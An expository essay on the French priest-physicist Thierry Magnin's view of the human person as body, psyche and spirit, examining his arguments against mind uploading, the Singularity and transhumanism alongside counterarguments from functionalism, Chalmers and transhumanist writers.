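# Thierry Magnin on the human mind, machines and artificial intelligence

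## Who is Thierry Magnin, and what does Magnin think a human being is?

Thierry Magnin (born 1953) is a French Catholic priest, physicist and theologian who writes about what biotechnology, brain technology and artificial intelligence mean for our idea of a human being. His central claim is that a person is a unity of body, psyche and spirit. On this view, seeing people only as a set of functions to upgrade misses most of what a person is. Magnin bases both his objections to transhumanism and his account of what machines can take over from people on that claim.

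### Career and books

Magnin trained as an engineer and physicist. He holds doctorates in both physics and theology, according to the press release announcing his retirement (Université Catholique de Lille, 2025). His own research was some distance from the study of minds and genes. His library record, RelBib's *Magnin, Thierry 1953-*, includes a title on how corrosion and deformation interact in materials. Much of his argument draws on biology, where he relies on other people's findings. He knows the field better than most theologians do, because he took part in the work of a biology laboratory at the Catholic University of Lyon while he was the university's rector.

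Magnin was vicar general (the bishop's deputy) of the diocese of Saint-Étienne until 2010. He then became rector in Lyon, and was in that post when his main texts on the human person appeared. In November 2018 the French bishops elected him secretary general of their conference, to start on 1 July 2019, according to the Conférence des évêques de France's *Une assemblée marquée par la rencontre des personnes victimes de pédophilie* (2018). He held that office when he appeared before the independent commission on sexual abuse in the Church (CIASE) on 28 November 2019, according to the commission's minutes, *Compte rendu de l’audition de Mgr Éric de Moulins-Beaufort* (2020). Université Catholique de Lille (2024) listed him as delegated president-rector for humanities and student life for the academic year 2024–2025. He retired from Lille in 2025, and the university said he would continue his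 ministry in the diocese as delegate for Christian social thought. Although he held these offices, his books present his own arguments and are not Church teaching.

Three books carry most of the argument:

- *Les nouvelles biotechnologies en question* (2013) is a short introduction to the ethics of engineering living things, and Magnin wants ethics to be part of the research project, not a censor standing outside it.
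- *Penser l'humain au temps de l'homme augmenté* (2017) asks what becomes of older ideas of humanity once technology can alter the genome and the brain. Cassou-Mounat (2018) reviewed it, under the book's own title, in the journal *Projet*.
- *Foi et neurosciences* (2022) takes the discussion to brain science, as a "dialogue on the living human being". Gagnon (2024) reviewed it in *Compte-rendu de Thierry Magnin, Foi et neurosciences*.

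Magnin has also written articles, including one in English, *Vulnerability at the Heart of the Ethical Implications of New Biotechnologies* (2015), which treats vulnerability as a feature of every living being. He and Mathieu Guillermin wrote a 2017 article on big data in biomedical research, listed on the staff page *Mathieu Guillermin* at UCLy in Lyon. *Prendre soin de l’humain « robuste et vulnérable » au temps des technosciences* (Magnin, 2017) is the most convenient statement of his whole position, and restates some main points of his book from the same year.

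### Four terms

Technosciences are fields in which finding out how something works and building it have become one activity. Magnin's usual example is synthetic biology. Flocco and Guyonvarch (2021), in *Une autre façon de faire de la science*, write that it aims both to produce knowledge about living things and to construct living things from scratch with functions that do not exist in nature.

Transhumanism is a movement to use technology to take human beings past their biological limits, including ageing and death. The biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word in 1957 for an artificial evolution of humanity through "positive" eugenics, according to a 2021 review in La Vie des idées of a book by the philosopher Thierry Hoquet. Today the movement is loose, but *Anthropologie chrétienne et transhumanisme* lists features its strands share, including the pursuit of long life, a love of technology,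 a minimal morality and "morphological freedom", the freedom to reshape one's own body. Magnin does not always distinguish between the strands. He first speaks of "certain currents" whose members want to live indefinitely, then a sentence or two later describes transhumanist ideology in the singular.

The Singularity is a predicted point after which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and humans can no longer predict or control change. In 2018, the year Magnin's main book appeared, La Vie des idées cited Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's sceptical book *Le mythe de la singularité* (2017) as dispelling the fear of a runaway AI.

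Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind to a computer by copying the organisation of the brain. Magnin says some AI specialists dream of getting rid of the body, which they see as a cumbersome, ageing vehicle. The idea only makes sense if the body is a replaceable support for whatever really matters about a person, and Magnin does not think it is.

### Body, psyche and spirit

In *De la robustesse du cyborg à la vulnérabilité de l'humain*, an essay from his years as rector in Lyon, Magnin wrote that a human being is a complex whole of body, psyche and spirit. This whole constantly interacts with its surroundings, in which he includes nature, social relations, culture and spirituality. He calls this view a "ternary anthropology", using "anthropology" in its theological sense of an account of what a human being is.

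The body is the biological side of a person, including the genes, organs and brain, which a doctor or bioengineer can act on. The psyche includes learning, emotion, handling stress and self-control. Magnin doesn't formally define spirit in either essay. Going by how he uses the word, it covers a private inner life, the freedom that grows there, and an openness to the infinite, which for a priest means God. He says all human beings have all three dimensions, so unbelievers have a spirit too. He once calls the person "tripartite", which suggests separable parts, but elsewhere he stresses the union of the three dimensions and even their "mixture".

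Magnin's most concrete examples of how body and psyche affect each other come from training. He grants that a device that stimulates a student's brain and memory before an exam might help under certain conditions, but the student also has to stand back from the material and think, and needs *savoir-être*, roughly knowing how to conduct oneself. Future astronauts reach a high level of technical and physical performance with a good deal of psychological support, including work on their inner life and judgement, because they will have to cope with stress and unforeseen events. A top athlete with exceptional physical capacities will still lose if self-mastery fails at the first setback. So improving the body can help the psyche, and the psyche can improve or ruin what the body is able to do. Learning also reshapes the brain, and Magnin bases his case against seeing the mind as software on this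 plasticity.

This is a pretty sensible description, and a sports psychologist with no interest in religion could accept it. But nearly all of it concerns two of the three dimensions. Magnin's two essays share long passages, and comparing them shows where Magnin adds the third, the spiritual. In the cyborg essay, Magnin writes that living things let their lived experience reach them and change them. In the parallel sentence of the other essay, Magnin adds in brackets that this experience is psychic and spiritual in humans. The biology behind both sentences is the same, and it supports the psychic part of the addition but provides no evidence for or against the spiritual part.

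In the cyborg essay, Magnin writes that respect for the unity of all three dimensions seems to him "signified and called for" by the links that researchers find between biology and psyche. He treats these links as a sign, not a proof. A believer may reasonably read the evidence that way, but someone else may see no sign in it.

Magnin's view differs from two better-known ones, dualism and materialism. Dualists hold that a person consists of a body and a soul, two different kinds of thing joined for a lifetime. Ganoczy (2004) points out in *Cerveau et conscience en anthropologie théologique* that Christian theology itself relied on a dualist philosophy for many centuries, so Magnin is partly correcting his own tradition when he says that the "simplifying" dualism that separates the biological from the psychic is no longer tenable. Materialists hold that a person is nothing more than biology,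 but Magnin maintains that the psyche is rooted in the biological without being limited to it.

The biology rules out the dualism Magnin actually names, in which body and psyche run in separate compartments. It doesn't rule out classic dualism, such as that of Descartes, who thought that mind and body act on each other all the time. It is also compatible with materialism, because a materialist will say that learning is something brains do, so when learning changes a brain, one brain process has changed another. Ganoczy observed that brain research leads some people to a materialist conception of the person and others to a non-materialist one, with both camps accepting evolution. That seems right, and it means that Magnin's middle position is a philosophical interpretation, which may be a good one but which the findings don't require.

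The threefold scheme is also much older than neuroscience. Wilson finds a three-part account of the human being throughout the thought of the early Christian theologian Origen, and asks how it relates to the philosophers' triad of *sôma*, *psychè* and *nous* (body, soul and intellect). Origen's third term was *pneuma*, or spirit. Whether the highest part of a human being is an intellect or a spirit was therefore already an open question. French uses a single word for both.

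### The two meanings of "esprit"

*Esprit* can mean mind, in the sense of thought and intellect, or spirit, and Magnin uses it both ways within a few pages. When he describes the dream of transferring "notre esprit" to a robot by uploading the brain, it has to mean mind, because no one in AI is proposing to upload a person's openness to God. When he writes of "corps-psychisme-esprit", it has to mean spirit, because thought and learning already belong to the psyche and "body, psyche and mind" would include them twice.

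French-speaking theologians do not all divide the human being as Magnin does. In *Une juste place pour le corps, l’esprit et l’âme*, Bauer (2024) introduces himself as having the body of a man 1.83 metres tall, the *esprit* of a university professor and the *âme* (soul) of a Reformed Protestant. In that sentence at least, he uses *esprit* for the intellect and *âme* for the religious side. He then deliberately blurs these categories by giving himself the soul of a marathon runner.

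This ambiguity matters because it could hide a gap in an argument about machines. Someone who showed that no computer has *esprit* in the sense of an inner life open to God would still need a separate argument to show that no computer has *esprit* in the sense of a mind.

### Becoming oneself

A list of dimensions leaves out how someone grows into a person. Magnin draws on Maurice Zundel to explain this. Zundel was a twentieth-century Swiss Catholic priest, though Magnin introduces him only as a philosopher.

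Zundel starts from the idea that each of us is born a self, a *moi*, but a "prefabricated" one in which nothing is yet our own. We come from the plants and the animals, Zundel wrote; we are a crumb of the universe, and our unconscious carries the demands of the species and its will to last. A child has received everything and still has everything to develop, which Zundel regards as a form of poverty. Magnin adds that it is a form of vulnerability, because the child needs other people to become itself. Liedo and Rueda (2021), in *In Defense of Posthuman Vulnerability*, distinguish vulnerability as a universal condition of human life from exposure to particular harms in particular situations, and Magnin plainly means the universal condition.

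The prefabricated self gradually discovers that it is conscious and unique, and that it has an interior where nobody else can go. It also feels a push to go beyond itself and take charge of its life. For Magnin, autonomy means being unique *and* in relation with others, rather than being independent of them. People receive from others what reveals them to themselves. The given *moi* turns into a *soi*, a self of one's own, by receiving and then giving. Biological determinisms stop carrying the person along, though the person always builds a life through them. Freedom has to be won, partly by learning to have grounds for one's choices. This is why Zundel describes human roots as lying ahead of us instead of behind. Magnin finds a similar thought, from another tradition, in the writer François Cheng, for whom each person's fulfilment lies ahead.

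The early stages of Magnin's account are descriptive, though the language is poetic. Evolution and heredity do shape what a newborn starts with, and infants do need other people. One can accept this without accepting that the unconscious contains the history of the universe. Psychologists can also study the claim that we become ourselves through relationships. Calling the result freedom, however, is a contestable philosophical claim. A determinist could accept every stage and reply that the causes have only multiplied, from genes to parents to habits to reasons. Magnin answers by pointing to what people experience when they take charge of their lives, but a determinist won't regard that experience as decisive.

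Magnin alludes to faith when he writes that the self discovers that it is "inhabited". He doesn't say by whom, but since this is a conversation between two priests, he presumably means God. A few lines later, he writes that the person finds that he is "traversed by infinity", a phrase he credits to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician and religious thinker. Magnin sees this infinity as a true source of freedom and growth.

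Magnin closes the essay with a better-known saying of Pascal's, *l'homme passe infiniment l'homme* (man infinitely surpasses man), and says that this is our real "augmentation". Transhumanists also want human beings to surpass themselves, but they seek this through better performance, while Magnin seeks it through a growth that involves body, psyche and spirit together, with technology as a possible help. He credits palliative-care staff with already treating people in this way. In the *Pensées*, Pascal follows the saying with an order to listen to God, because we cannot learn what we are by reason alone. A reader who doesn't share that faith can still agree that no description fully captures a human being, but will need another account of what people are growing towards.

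## Why does Magnin deny that a mind is information processed by a machine?

Magnin's appeal to Pascal rules out one popular description of a human being, in which the mind is software and the brain is the computer that runs it. His 2017 article on the "robust and vulnerable" human never explicitly rejects this description, but the rejection follows from its argument about living things in general, which begins with bacteria. The article doesn't discuss computation or the philosophical theories on which a machine could think. Magnin later wrote about the brain in *Foi et neurosciences*, and LUMSA's *Conference Programme and Abstracts* (2024) lists him as giving a keynote lecture on "Christian Thought, Humanism, AI and Neurosciences" that September.

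Magnin doesn't number the steps, but they go roughly like this:

1. Synthetic biologists simplify a living thing to a few chosen functions, so that they can rebuild it, control it and use it.
2. Transhumanists have adopted this way of thinking and apply it to people, whom they see as sets of biological performances to improve.
3. Over the same years, biologists have found living things more and more complex. What an organism lives through affects which of its genes are active and how its brain cells connect. Experience therefore changes biology, as well as the reverse.
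4. Organisms can change like this because they are plastic. They hold robustness, the capacity to maintain themselves under disturbance, in tension with vulnerability, which here means openness to change from outside.
5. In human beings this openness involves psychic and spiritual life as well as biology.
6. A person is therefore more than a set of functions or a program, and caring for a person takes more than improving the functions.

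### The engineer and the biologist

Magnin does not object to the first step as long as the living thing is a bacterium, since an engineer who wants the most out of a "living machine" has to simplify it. He worries that the same outlook then takes over the ethics, so that people ask only what a technology is useful for, often citing a noble medical aim when economic interests are also involved. He borrows the term "simplified man" from the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier, who is astonished that we consent to become one. Magnin thinks biology is abandoning "functionalism" just when biotechnology may be confining itself to it.

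The contrast is probably too sharp, because engineers also run into the complexity of living things, usually when a simplified organism doesn't behave as expected. In his 2015 paper, Magnin himself came to the subject of vulnerability through a paradox about robustness in engineered microbes, so engineering was part of how he discovered it.

The second step is the historical claim that transhumanists learned their outlook from people who edit genomes, and Magnin gives no evidence for it. In *Le serpenteau transhumaniste*, Rey says that the promise of moving a psyche onto a computer is not serious and comes from computer engineers who impose their own concepts on living things. People called the first electronic calculators "electronic brains", and later came to see the brain as a kind of computer. For mind uploading, at least, this seems a better explanation than Magnin's, since nothing about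 modifying a bacterium suggests that a mind is a file. But the idea could still be true even if its origin is dubious.

### What experience does to genes and brains

Epigenetics is the study of changes in gene activity that do not alter the DNA sequence. Cells attach chemical tags, such as methyl groups, to their DNA, and these tags help determine which genes a cell uses. This is partly why a liver cell and a nerve cell can share a genome but do different jobs. Magnin writes that in humans, nutrition, exercise, stress management, pleasure and social life can all affect these mechanisms. He quotes the science writer Joël de Rosnay, who is surprised that the body depends on how we live day to day as well as on a DNA "program".

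Bastiaan Heijmans and colleagues published a well-known human example in 2008. They compared people conceived during the Dutch famine of 1944–45 with siblings who had not been exposed to it. About sixty years later, the people conceived in the famine had fewer methyl groups on a gene involved in growth, apparently because of a few months of hunger before birth.

Magnin overreaches when he adds that what humans pass on to their descendants is partly the result of their behaviour. Parents do pass on habits, but that has nothing to do with epigenetics. If he means that descendants inherit epigenetic tags acquired in life, the human evidence is weak. Mammals erase most of these tags twice, once when they form eggs and sperm and again soon after fertilisation. The geneticist Bernhard Horsthemke reviewed the evidence in 2018 and accepted that such inheritance occurs in plants and worms. He found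 the human case inconclusive, largely because families also hand down genes, surroundings and culture, and researchers struggle to separate these. Even the Dutch result isn't a case of inheritance, because the famine reached the embryos directly. Magnin's argument would lose little without this claim, since it relies on the fact that experience changes the biology of the person who has it.

The evidence on the brain is stronger. Brain plasticity is the brain's capacity to rewire itself by forming and removing synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. The wiring shapes what a person experiences, and the experience then alters the wiring. The best example in Magnin's article appears in a list of medical marvels, before he introduces plasticity. The neuroscientist David Eagleman presented a vest that turns speech into vibrations on the skin, and people with hearing loss can learn to follow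 language with it in a few weeks. The vest only converts a signal. The wearer's brain has to learn that a pattern of vibrations on the back is a word, which it can do because its connections aren't fixed. The vest's engineers therefore rely on the complexity that Magnin says engineers overlook.

None of this shows that living things aren't mechanisms. A biologist who explains how a methyl group silences a gene has described an intricate function. The findings refute the idea that DNA is a complete program that the body merely executes, but not the idea that an organism, with its genes, tags, synapses and surroundings, is one very complicated process that a sufficiently good computer could in principle imitate. Magnin needs something else to get from complexity to "more than a program", and plasticity is supposed to provide it.

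### Robust and vulnerable

Magnin takes his account of plasticity from a book by Dominique Lambert and René Rezsöhazy on how snakes can come to have legs. Every living thing has a structure that holds it together and keeps it recognisably the same over time. It also has what Magnin calls "structures d'accueil", something like reception areas, through which outside influences enter and change it. Bone is a simple example, though not one of Magnin's. It keeps its shape for decades, but it thickens under regular load and thins during months in orbit.

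An organism that was too vulnerable would not survive, but a perfectly robust one could not adapt. Magnin therefore concludes that the "stainless" cyborg transhumanists hope for would be less and less alive. He distinguishes vulnerability in this sense from illness, although he admits that it may bring some fragility.

In the cyborg essay, Magnin takes as a starting point that vulnerability is an intrinsic property of living things ("nous postulons", we postulate), and adds that its degree varies a great deal from one to another. The postulate is reasonable, since biologists would struggle to name an organism that nothing outside it can change. But an argument against machine minds requires that only living things are plastic, not just that all of them are.

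### Are machines plastic too?

The second claim is hard to defend now. An artificial neural network consists of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections to improve the network's outputs. Olah (2026), a computer scientist at the AI company Anthropic, explains that developers grow an AI model from a structure inspired by the brain, feeding it an immense inheritance of human thought and language, rather than designing it part by part like an aeroplane. A brain physically rewires itself and the chips running a network do not, but the fair comparison is between the brain and the trained network, which is a product of its history. The trained network is also fairly robust, since engineers can often delete a good share of its connections without much harm.

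Magnin's own vocabulary makes the difficulty worse. He reports with approval that neuroscientists and psychoanalysts describe humans as "programmed to learn and innovate", a phrase that would also fit a neural network. He also reports that learning is distinctively human "par son ampleur" (by its extent), but machines can narrow a difference of extent.

A brain keeps changing until death, whereas developers usually fix a model's connections before releasing it. One could raise this difference in reply, but engineers chose it and could choose otherwise.

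Metabolism gives Magnin a better answer. An organism has to take in food and rebuild itself all the time or it stops existing. When it adapts, it adapts in order to go on living, and things can go well or badly for it. A neural network has no such stake in its own training. Someone else supplies the electricity, and the network makes no effort to keep itself going. Magnin does mention metabolism, in a list of the features of living things that also includes reproduction, organisation and information, but he builds nothing on it. (The list also shows that he doesn't deny that living things process information. He denies that this is all they do.)

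A person's life history might also support Magnin's argument. Zundel's child, who starts out having received everything from others, at first somewhat resembles a model trained on other people's words. Unlike the model, the child then grows up in one body, among particular people, and has to take charge of a life that will end.

The argument depends mainly on metabolism, the body and a life, because plasticity alone can't support it. These three things distinguish organisms from present machines, but they distinguish minds from machines only if a mind needs them, and an opponent will say that it doesn't.

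### Two kinds of functionalism

Among Magnin's opponents, functionalists have the most developed reason for saying that a mind is information processed by a machine. In the philosophy of mind, functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by what they do. Pain, for instance, is whatever state bodily damage typically causes and which makes its owner wince, complain and want it to stop. On that view, a silicon machine could be in pain if something inside it played the same role. Magnin also attacks "fonctionnalisme", but he uses the word for the habit of treating a living thing as a set of performances to improve.

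A person can hold either kind of functionalism without the other. A functionalist about the mind can think it monstrous to treat people as bundles of performances, and can include love, regret and contemplation among the states that need explaining. They could accept Magnin's biology and most of his ethics and still believe that a machine might have a mind. Magnin has quite a good case against treating people as bundles of performances, but it does not count against functionalism about the mind.

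Xerri (2019) comes closer to answering the question. He argues that researchers may model human thought on a computer, but that this is a working hypothesis, which people keep mistaking for a definition of a human being. A successful model doesn't prove that the thing modelled is nothing more than the model. That's a fair warning to anyone who thinks neuroscience has settled the matter, but it leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

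### Uploading a mind

The disagreement becomes concrete in the case of mind uploading. Magnin discusses mind uploading in only one sentence, so the objection to it has to come from the rest of the article.

A bare map of the brain's connections would record which nerve cells link to which, and much of what people learn is stored in those links. It would miss how strong each connection is, what chemicals are acting on the cells and which genes are active in them. The map would also be static, while the brain keeps changing, so the argument from plasticity works well against an upload of this kind. But a supporter of uploading would treat plasticity as one more feature to copy. The copy would have to run, and to include the rules by which connections strengthen and disappear, so that it kept learning as the brain had.

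A mind run as information on a machine would also lack a body, which for Magnin is one of the three dimensions of the person, and the surroundings and relationships through which someone becomes a self. He says the transhumanist's "simplified" human loses creativity, the ability to savour life, resilience in suffering and the capacity to join with others. A supporter of the idea could offer to simulate a body and a world as well. Magnin's best reply is that a simulated body doesn't metabolise anything, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. The supporter will answer that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and that thinking may be more like calculating than like raining. Nobody has a decisive argument on that point.

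*Transhumanisme*, an article in CNRS Le Journal, the magazine of France's national research centre, raises a more practical objection. It argues that the main obstacle to uploading a mind is that biology can't yet explain how a particular brain becomes a particular self. Without a theory of the self, nobody knows whether a copy must reproduce only the brain's synapses or also its molecules. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises uploading soon, but it doesn't show that uploading is impossible, because people can copy things they don't understand, as when someone who can't read Sanskrit photocopies a page of it.

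The philosopher David Chalmers has the best-known argument that a machine could in principle be conscious. He imagines surgeons replacing one of a patient's nerve cells with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the cell did, then replacing another, until no nerve cells remain. Since each chip does the work of its cell, the patient goes on talking as before, and still reports seeing red and feeling pain. If conscious experience has vanished by the end, either it disappeared all at once, when the surgeons replaced one particular cell among billions, or it faded gradually while the patient, perfectly rational, kept sincerely insisting that it was as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe. He concludes that experience most likely survives, and that it depends on how a brain is organised, not on what it is made of.

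Magnin can't dismiss Chalmers's argument as materialism, because Chalmers isn't a materialist. Chalmers thinks consciousness is something beyond the physical, which laws of nature connect to the right kind of organisation. Plasticity doesn't help Magnin either, since a chip that does everything a nerve cell does must also change as the cell would have changed. Magnin could argue that such a chip is impossible because a nerve cell's work depends on its being alive. He would then need to show that being alive affects experience in some way other than through the cell's signals, and his biological arguments don't show that.

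Still, Chalmers's argument supports uploading less than it seems to. His patient loses only the nerve cells and keeps a heartbeat, a family and a past, whereas a mind on a server would have no body at all. The argument also doesn't establish who the upload would be. If technicians scanned a brain without harming it and started the copy next door, the original person would still be in the scanner and would continue to age. Gradual replacement avoids this problem because it never creates a second person. So one could accept everything Chalmers says about experience and agree with Magnin that the usual dream of escaping the body by copying the brain is confused.

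### Does any of this point to a spirit?

The fifth step of Magnin's argument brings in the spiritual. The evidence about genes and synapses has no bearing on that, but research on the brain during religious experience may. Koechlin (2023), a neuroscientist, reports that mystical experience has a reality in the brain, but that it involves no special "mystical" area, only regions that people use every day for vision and for sensing their own bodies. A materialist will take this as a sign that nothing unusual is going on, but the finding fits Magnin's view equally well, because if spirit is mingled with body and psyche, one would expect it to use the same brain as everything else.

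Ganoczy remarks that scientists both for materialism (Jean-Pierre Changeux and Gerhard Vollmer) and against it (John Eccles and Antonio Damasio) go beyond their competence when they build a whole account of the human being on brain research. Magnin is more cautious, at least in his wording. He puts "signe" in quotation marks even in the heading of his section on plasticity.

The spirit also raises a problem about uploading that Magnin's article doesn't address. Suppose a copy reproduced someone's whole psyche, including memories and affections. If the spirit did not come with the copy, it seems separable from the psyche, which brings Magnin close to the dualism he wants to leave. If the spirit did come with it, a machine could have a spirit. He can avoid both conclusions by insisting that the unity belongs to a living body and that no copy of that body's organisation would be a living body.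 That position is consistent, but it rests the whole case against uploading on the living body, and Magnin says much less about why a mind needs one than about how experience changes it.

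## Why does Magnin reject the Singularity and the transhumanist project?

Uploading is one of several hopes that transhumanists attach to the Singularity. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its modern form in a 1993 essay. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create an intelligence greater than their own, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. As Philosophie magazine's *Enquête dans la Silicon Valley* (2014) explains, Vinge saw several routes to such an intelligence. Computers might surpass humans on their own, people might join themselves closely to computers, or biologists might improve the brain.

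The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which set the date at 2045. By then, he wrote, the non-biological intelligence created each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. He expects people to merge with the machines. Bettens (2022), in *Festival «Il est une foi»*, reports Kurzweil's 2015 forecast that brains would be joined to electronics from the 2030s.

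Magnin doesn't discuss these predictions in either of his two essays, though a booklet he cites for Eagleman's vest, by Fondation Télécom (2015), has a chapter on the road to the Singularity. The word "singularité" occurs once in his 2017 article, where it means the uniqueness of an individual organism, and Kurzweil appears only in a footnote, as co-author of a book on living forever. The abstract of Magnin (2019), in *La mesure humaine dans le post et le transhumanisme*, and the announcement of a lecture he gave in Bourges, Foi et Culture's *Penser l’homme au temps du transhumanisme* (2021), also focus on transhumanist projects. Any objection he has to the Singularity therefore has to be inferred from his objections to transhumanism.

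Those objections apply to the routes that involve the human body, but not to a computer that surpasses us by itself, which is how Leroux and Larivée define the Singularity in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*. Engineers could build very capable AI without uploading anyone or extending anyone's life. Forecasts about computers also have a different record from forecasts about the body. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recalls that in 1990 Kurzweil predicted a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, which happened in 1997, but adds that nobody knows how to collect memories from a living brain. CNRS Le Journal is therefore too sweeping when it calls all the transhumanists' predictions false. Magnin could be right about everything that follows without knowing when, or whether, machines will outthink us.

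### From the repaired to the augmented human

Magnin begins with medical uses of technology that he welcomes. In the cyborg essay, he describes a twenty-year-old man who lost the use of his arms and legs in a motorcycle accident. Doctors were fitting the man with electronic chips to control artificial arms, which Magnin calls a "return to life". He is equally positive about cochlear implants and, with a warning about the risks, deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease.

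Magnin then turns to smart glasses and to Cyborg Nest, a British company that offered healthy people an implant for sensing north and invited them to "design your evolution". He sees a slide ("glissement") here from the hope of repairing people to the far more troubling idea of augmenting them. French Catholics were already worrying about this. At a conference in Lille in November 2014, Archbishop Laurent Ulrich asked whether we would pass gently from "repaired" to "augmented" man (proceedings in Semaines sociales de France, *L’homme et les technosciences, le défi*, 2015).

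Magnin is disturbed that some people want to use augmentation to live indefinitely and perhaps to have no limits at all. He says the wish to increase human capacities is old and not necessarily bad, and he would even welcome a better memory or stronger immune defences, under certain conditions.

The Catholic philosopher Capelle-Dumont (2017) discusses Kurzweil's Singularity by name in *Le transhumanisme*. He doubts that the augmented human leads continuously to the transhumanist project, and sees a "qualitative leap" between them. This fits Magnin's own judgements better than the idea of a gradual slide, since a person can accept a memory implant and still refuse immortality.

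### A life without limits

Magnin calls transhumanist aims "often dangerous" because transhumanists want to take people out of the human condition. They promise "another world" on earth, with no limits and practically no contingency. He doesn't define contingency, but he seems to mean things we neither choose nor control, such as the family we are born into or a motorcycle accident.

This describes some transhumanists well. Calheiros (2019), in *Aspirations métaphysiques et attentes eschatologiques chez les transhumanistes*, finds that they regard mortality as the most intolerable lack in human life. But a transhumanist can still expect to die, because the only belief that all transhumanists share, according to Mazauric in a paper for the Académie de Nîmes, is that reason and technology can, and should, fundamentally improve the human condition.

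Magnin uses the "invulnerable cyborg" as an image for the whole programme. He places it in a long tradition of the "man of iron", who masters everything and always knows what he needs to know. He has already argued from biology that such a being would be less alive, and he adds that it would be less human.

Magnin's biological argument works against becoming a creature that nothing could affect, but hardly anyone wants that. Cyborg Nest's implant makes its wearer more open to the environment, because it lets them feel something there that other people can't. By Magnin's own standard, the wearer should be slightly more alive. Magnin also separates vulnerability from illness, so a transhumanist can agree with him and propose to cure illness while keeping that openness.

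Magnin has to base "less human" on something other than biology, and he bases it on an attitude he calls the idol of omnipotence. An idol, in the biblical sense, is a thing people make and then worship. He blames this attitude rather than the technology. The immortal cyborg hero, he writes, is the image of a man "tired by his limits". He thinks Westerners absorb the idol through their upbringing in a competitive world, and that belief in all-powerful technoscience is one form of it.

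This argument has some merit, and it applies equally to people without implants, such as a boss who can't admit a mistake. But it is a weak argument against a particular project, because the resulting drug would be the same whether a researcher worked on ageing out of vanity or because she watched her mother lose her memory.

Jean-Michel Besnier's "simplified man" is a secular version of the critique. As Magnin reports it, Besnier objects to a humanity conceived only as a "rational agent" and trained for efficiency in narrow tasks. Besnier wants people to revolt by insisting on their complexity and inner life as signs of their freedom. The subtitle of his 2012 book refers to the star key on a telephone, which callers press to get through an automated menu, so they have to behave a bit like machines to be served by one. The introduction to Besnier (2023) considers much stranger futures, including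 posthumans who have shed their bodies and become software. The telephone menu is better evidence for the critique because it already exists and people can recognise it without believing in God or in cyborgs.

### Growing by way of weakness

Magnin contrasts the cyborg with a person "on the way to fulfilment", an apprentice who is both humble and bold. He writes that in Christian tradition there is human greatness even in weakness. He wants people to stop denying their weaknesses, though not to remain in them, because a weakness that a person works on can become a place of growth. This applies Zundel's account of becoming a self to adults who have lost something.

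His evidence is the testimony of disabled people. He says that many of them use the most advanced technology available, and have also received more life, more intelligence and more love from within their weakness. They have overcome the barriers created by the way others looked at them, and have moved past their own view of themselves. Their testimony is a counterexample to the idea that the worth of a life depends on how well its functions perform, because that idea implies that their lives are poor, and they say otherwise.

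However, Magnin quotes none of these people, and a theologian's essay is less likely to include those whom disability embittered. Many disabled people also dislike serving as inspiration for everyone else. Better evidence comes from a study published in 1999, for which Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. More than half of those with moderate to serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. That supports Magnin's point that a person can lose functions and still have a good life. It doesn't show that the loss caused the growth, or that the same people would turn down a cure. Magnin doesn't say they should turn one down, and he is glad about the young man's artificial arms, so he evidently doesn't think anyone should stay paralysed for the sake of personal development.

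### Will it fail, would it do harm, or is it a mistake about people?

People who dislike transhumanism often conflate three claims: that the project will fail, that it would harm people if it succeeded, and that it rests on a false picture of what a person is. In *Le transhumanisme en question(s)*, Travier makes a related distinction between asking whether we control the means and judging the ends.

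Rey argues that the transhumanist project will fail, at least at immortality and uploading, but Magnin barely makes that argument. He calls the promise a "great illusion" and observes that in science fiction a grain of sand usually jams the invulnerable machine, but this is a plot device and gives no engineering reason to expect failure.

Magnin says more about harm, though part of it is harm from the project failing. When he warns of great disillusionment with tragic consequences, he is describing people who believed a promise that didn't come true. He also thinks that if the project succeeded, people would lose their creativity, and he worries that only a few would have access. The worry about access is reasonable, and it applies to most expensive medicine. His claim about creativity needs evidence that he doesn't give, because a better memory might make someone more or less creative.

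Magnin mainly argues that transhumanism rests on a false picture of the person. He spends most of both essays showing that a person is more than a set of functions, which would remain true even if every transhumanist forecast were correct. But this claim rules out very little of the transhumanist project. Someone could accept his whole account of body, psyche and spirit and still want to live to 150, with more time to grow in all three.

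### Is refusing enhancement just resignation?

Laurent Alexandre, a French doctor and entrepreneur, thinks religious critics preach resignation. *L'homme du futur* (de Lorgeril, 2019) recounts a radio debate with Rey in December 2017 in which Alexandre asked for a middle way between the megalomania of the big technology companies and religions that teach us "to accept our lot, accept death". The philosopher Luc Ferry reaches a similar view through the history of ideas. He defends a "second humanism", which holds that human beings, unlike animals, are not prisoners of a natural programme. If that's right, going beyond what nature gave us is the most human thing we do, and a critic who appeals to natural limits has misunderstood human nature.

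The charge has force, because the history of medicine is largely a history of people refusing to accept their lot. Nick Bostrom, who helped draft the Transhumanist Declaration, and Toby Ord sharpened the point in 2006 with the reversal test. Under this test, someone who thinks it would be bad to increase a human trait, and also bad to reduce it, needs a reason for thinking that the present level is about the best one. Hardly anyone believes that we'd grow wiser if we all died at fifty, so those who object to longer lives need to explain why eighty-odd years is the right amount.

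Transhumanists add that wanting to relieve suffering and slow ageing insults no one, just as a doctor who treats arthritis doesn't think less of the patient. The Transhumanist Declaration, in the 2002 version that de Lorgeril quotes, claims a moral right to enhancement only for those who want it. It also supports the well-being of everything that has feelings, whether the brain is human, artificial, posthuman or animal. On that view a person counts because she can feel, however badly her body performs, which is quite different from the reduction to functions that Magnin attacks. De Lorgeril raises the serious objection that this makes dignity depend on a working brain and leaves nothing distinctively human. Magnin does not make this objection in his essays.

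Some of Magnin's opponents do hold the view he objects to. In the same debate, Rey criticised Alexandre for describing the brain as "a computer made of meat", and Alexandre played the phrase down but didn't disown it. But the case for treating ageing doesn't depend on that description of the brain.

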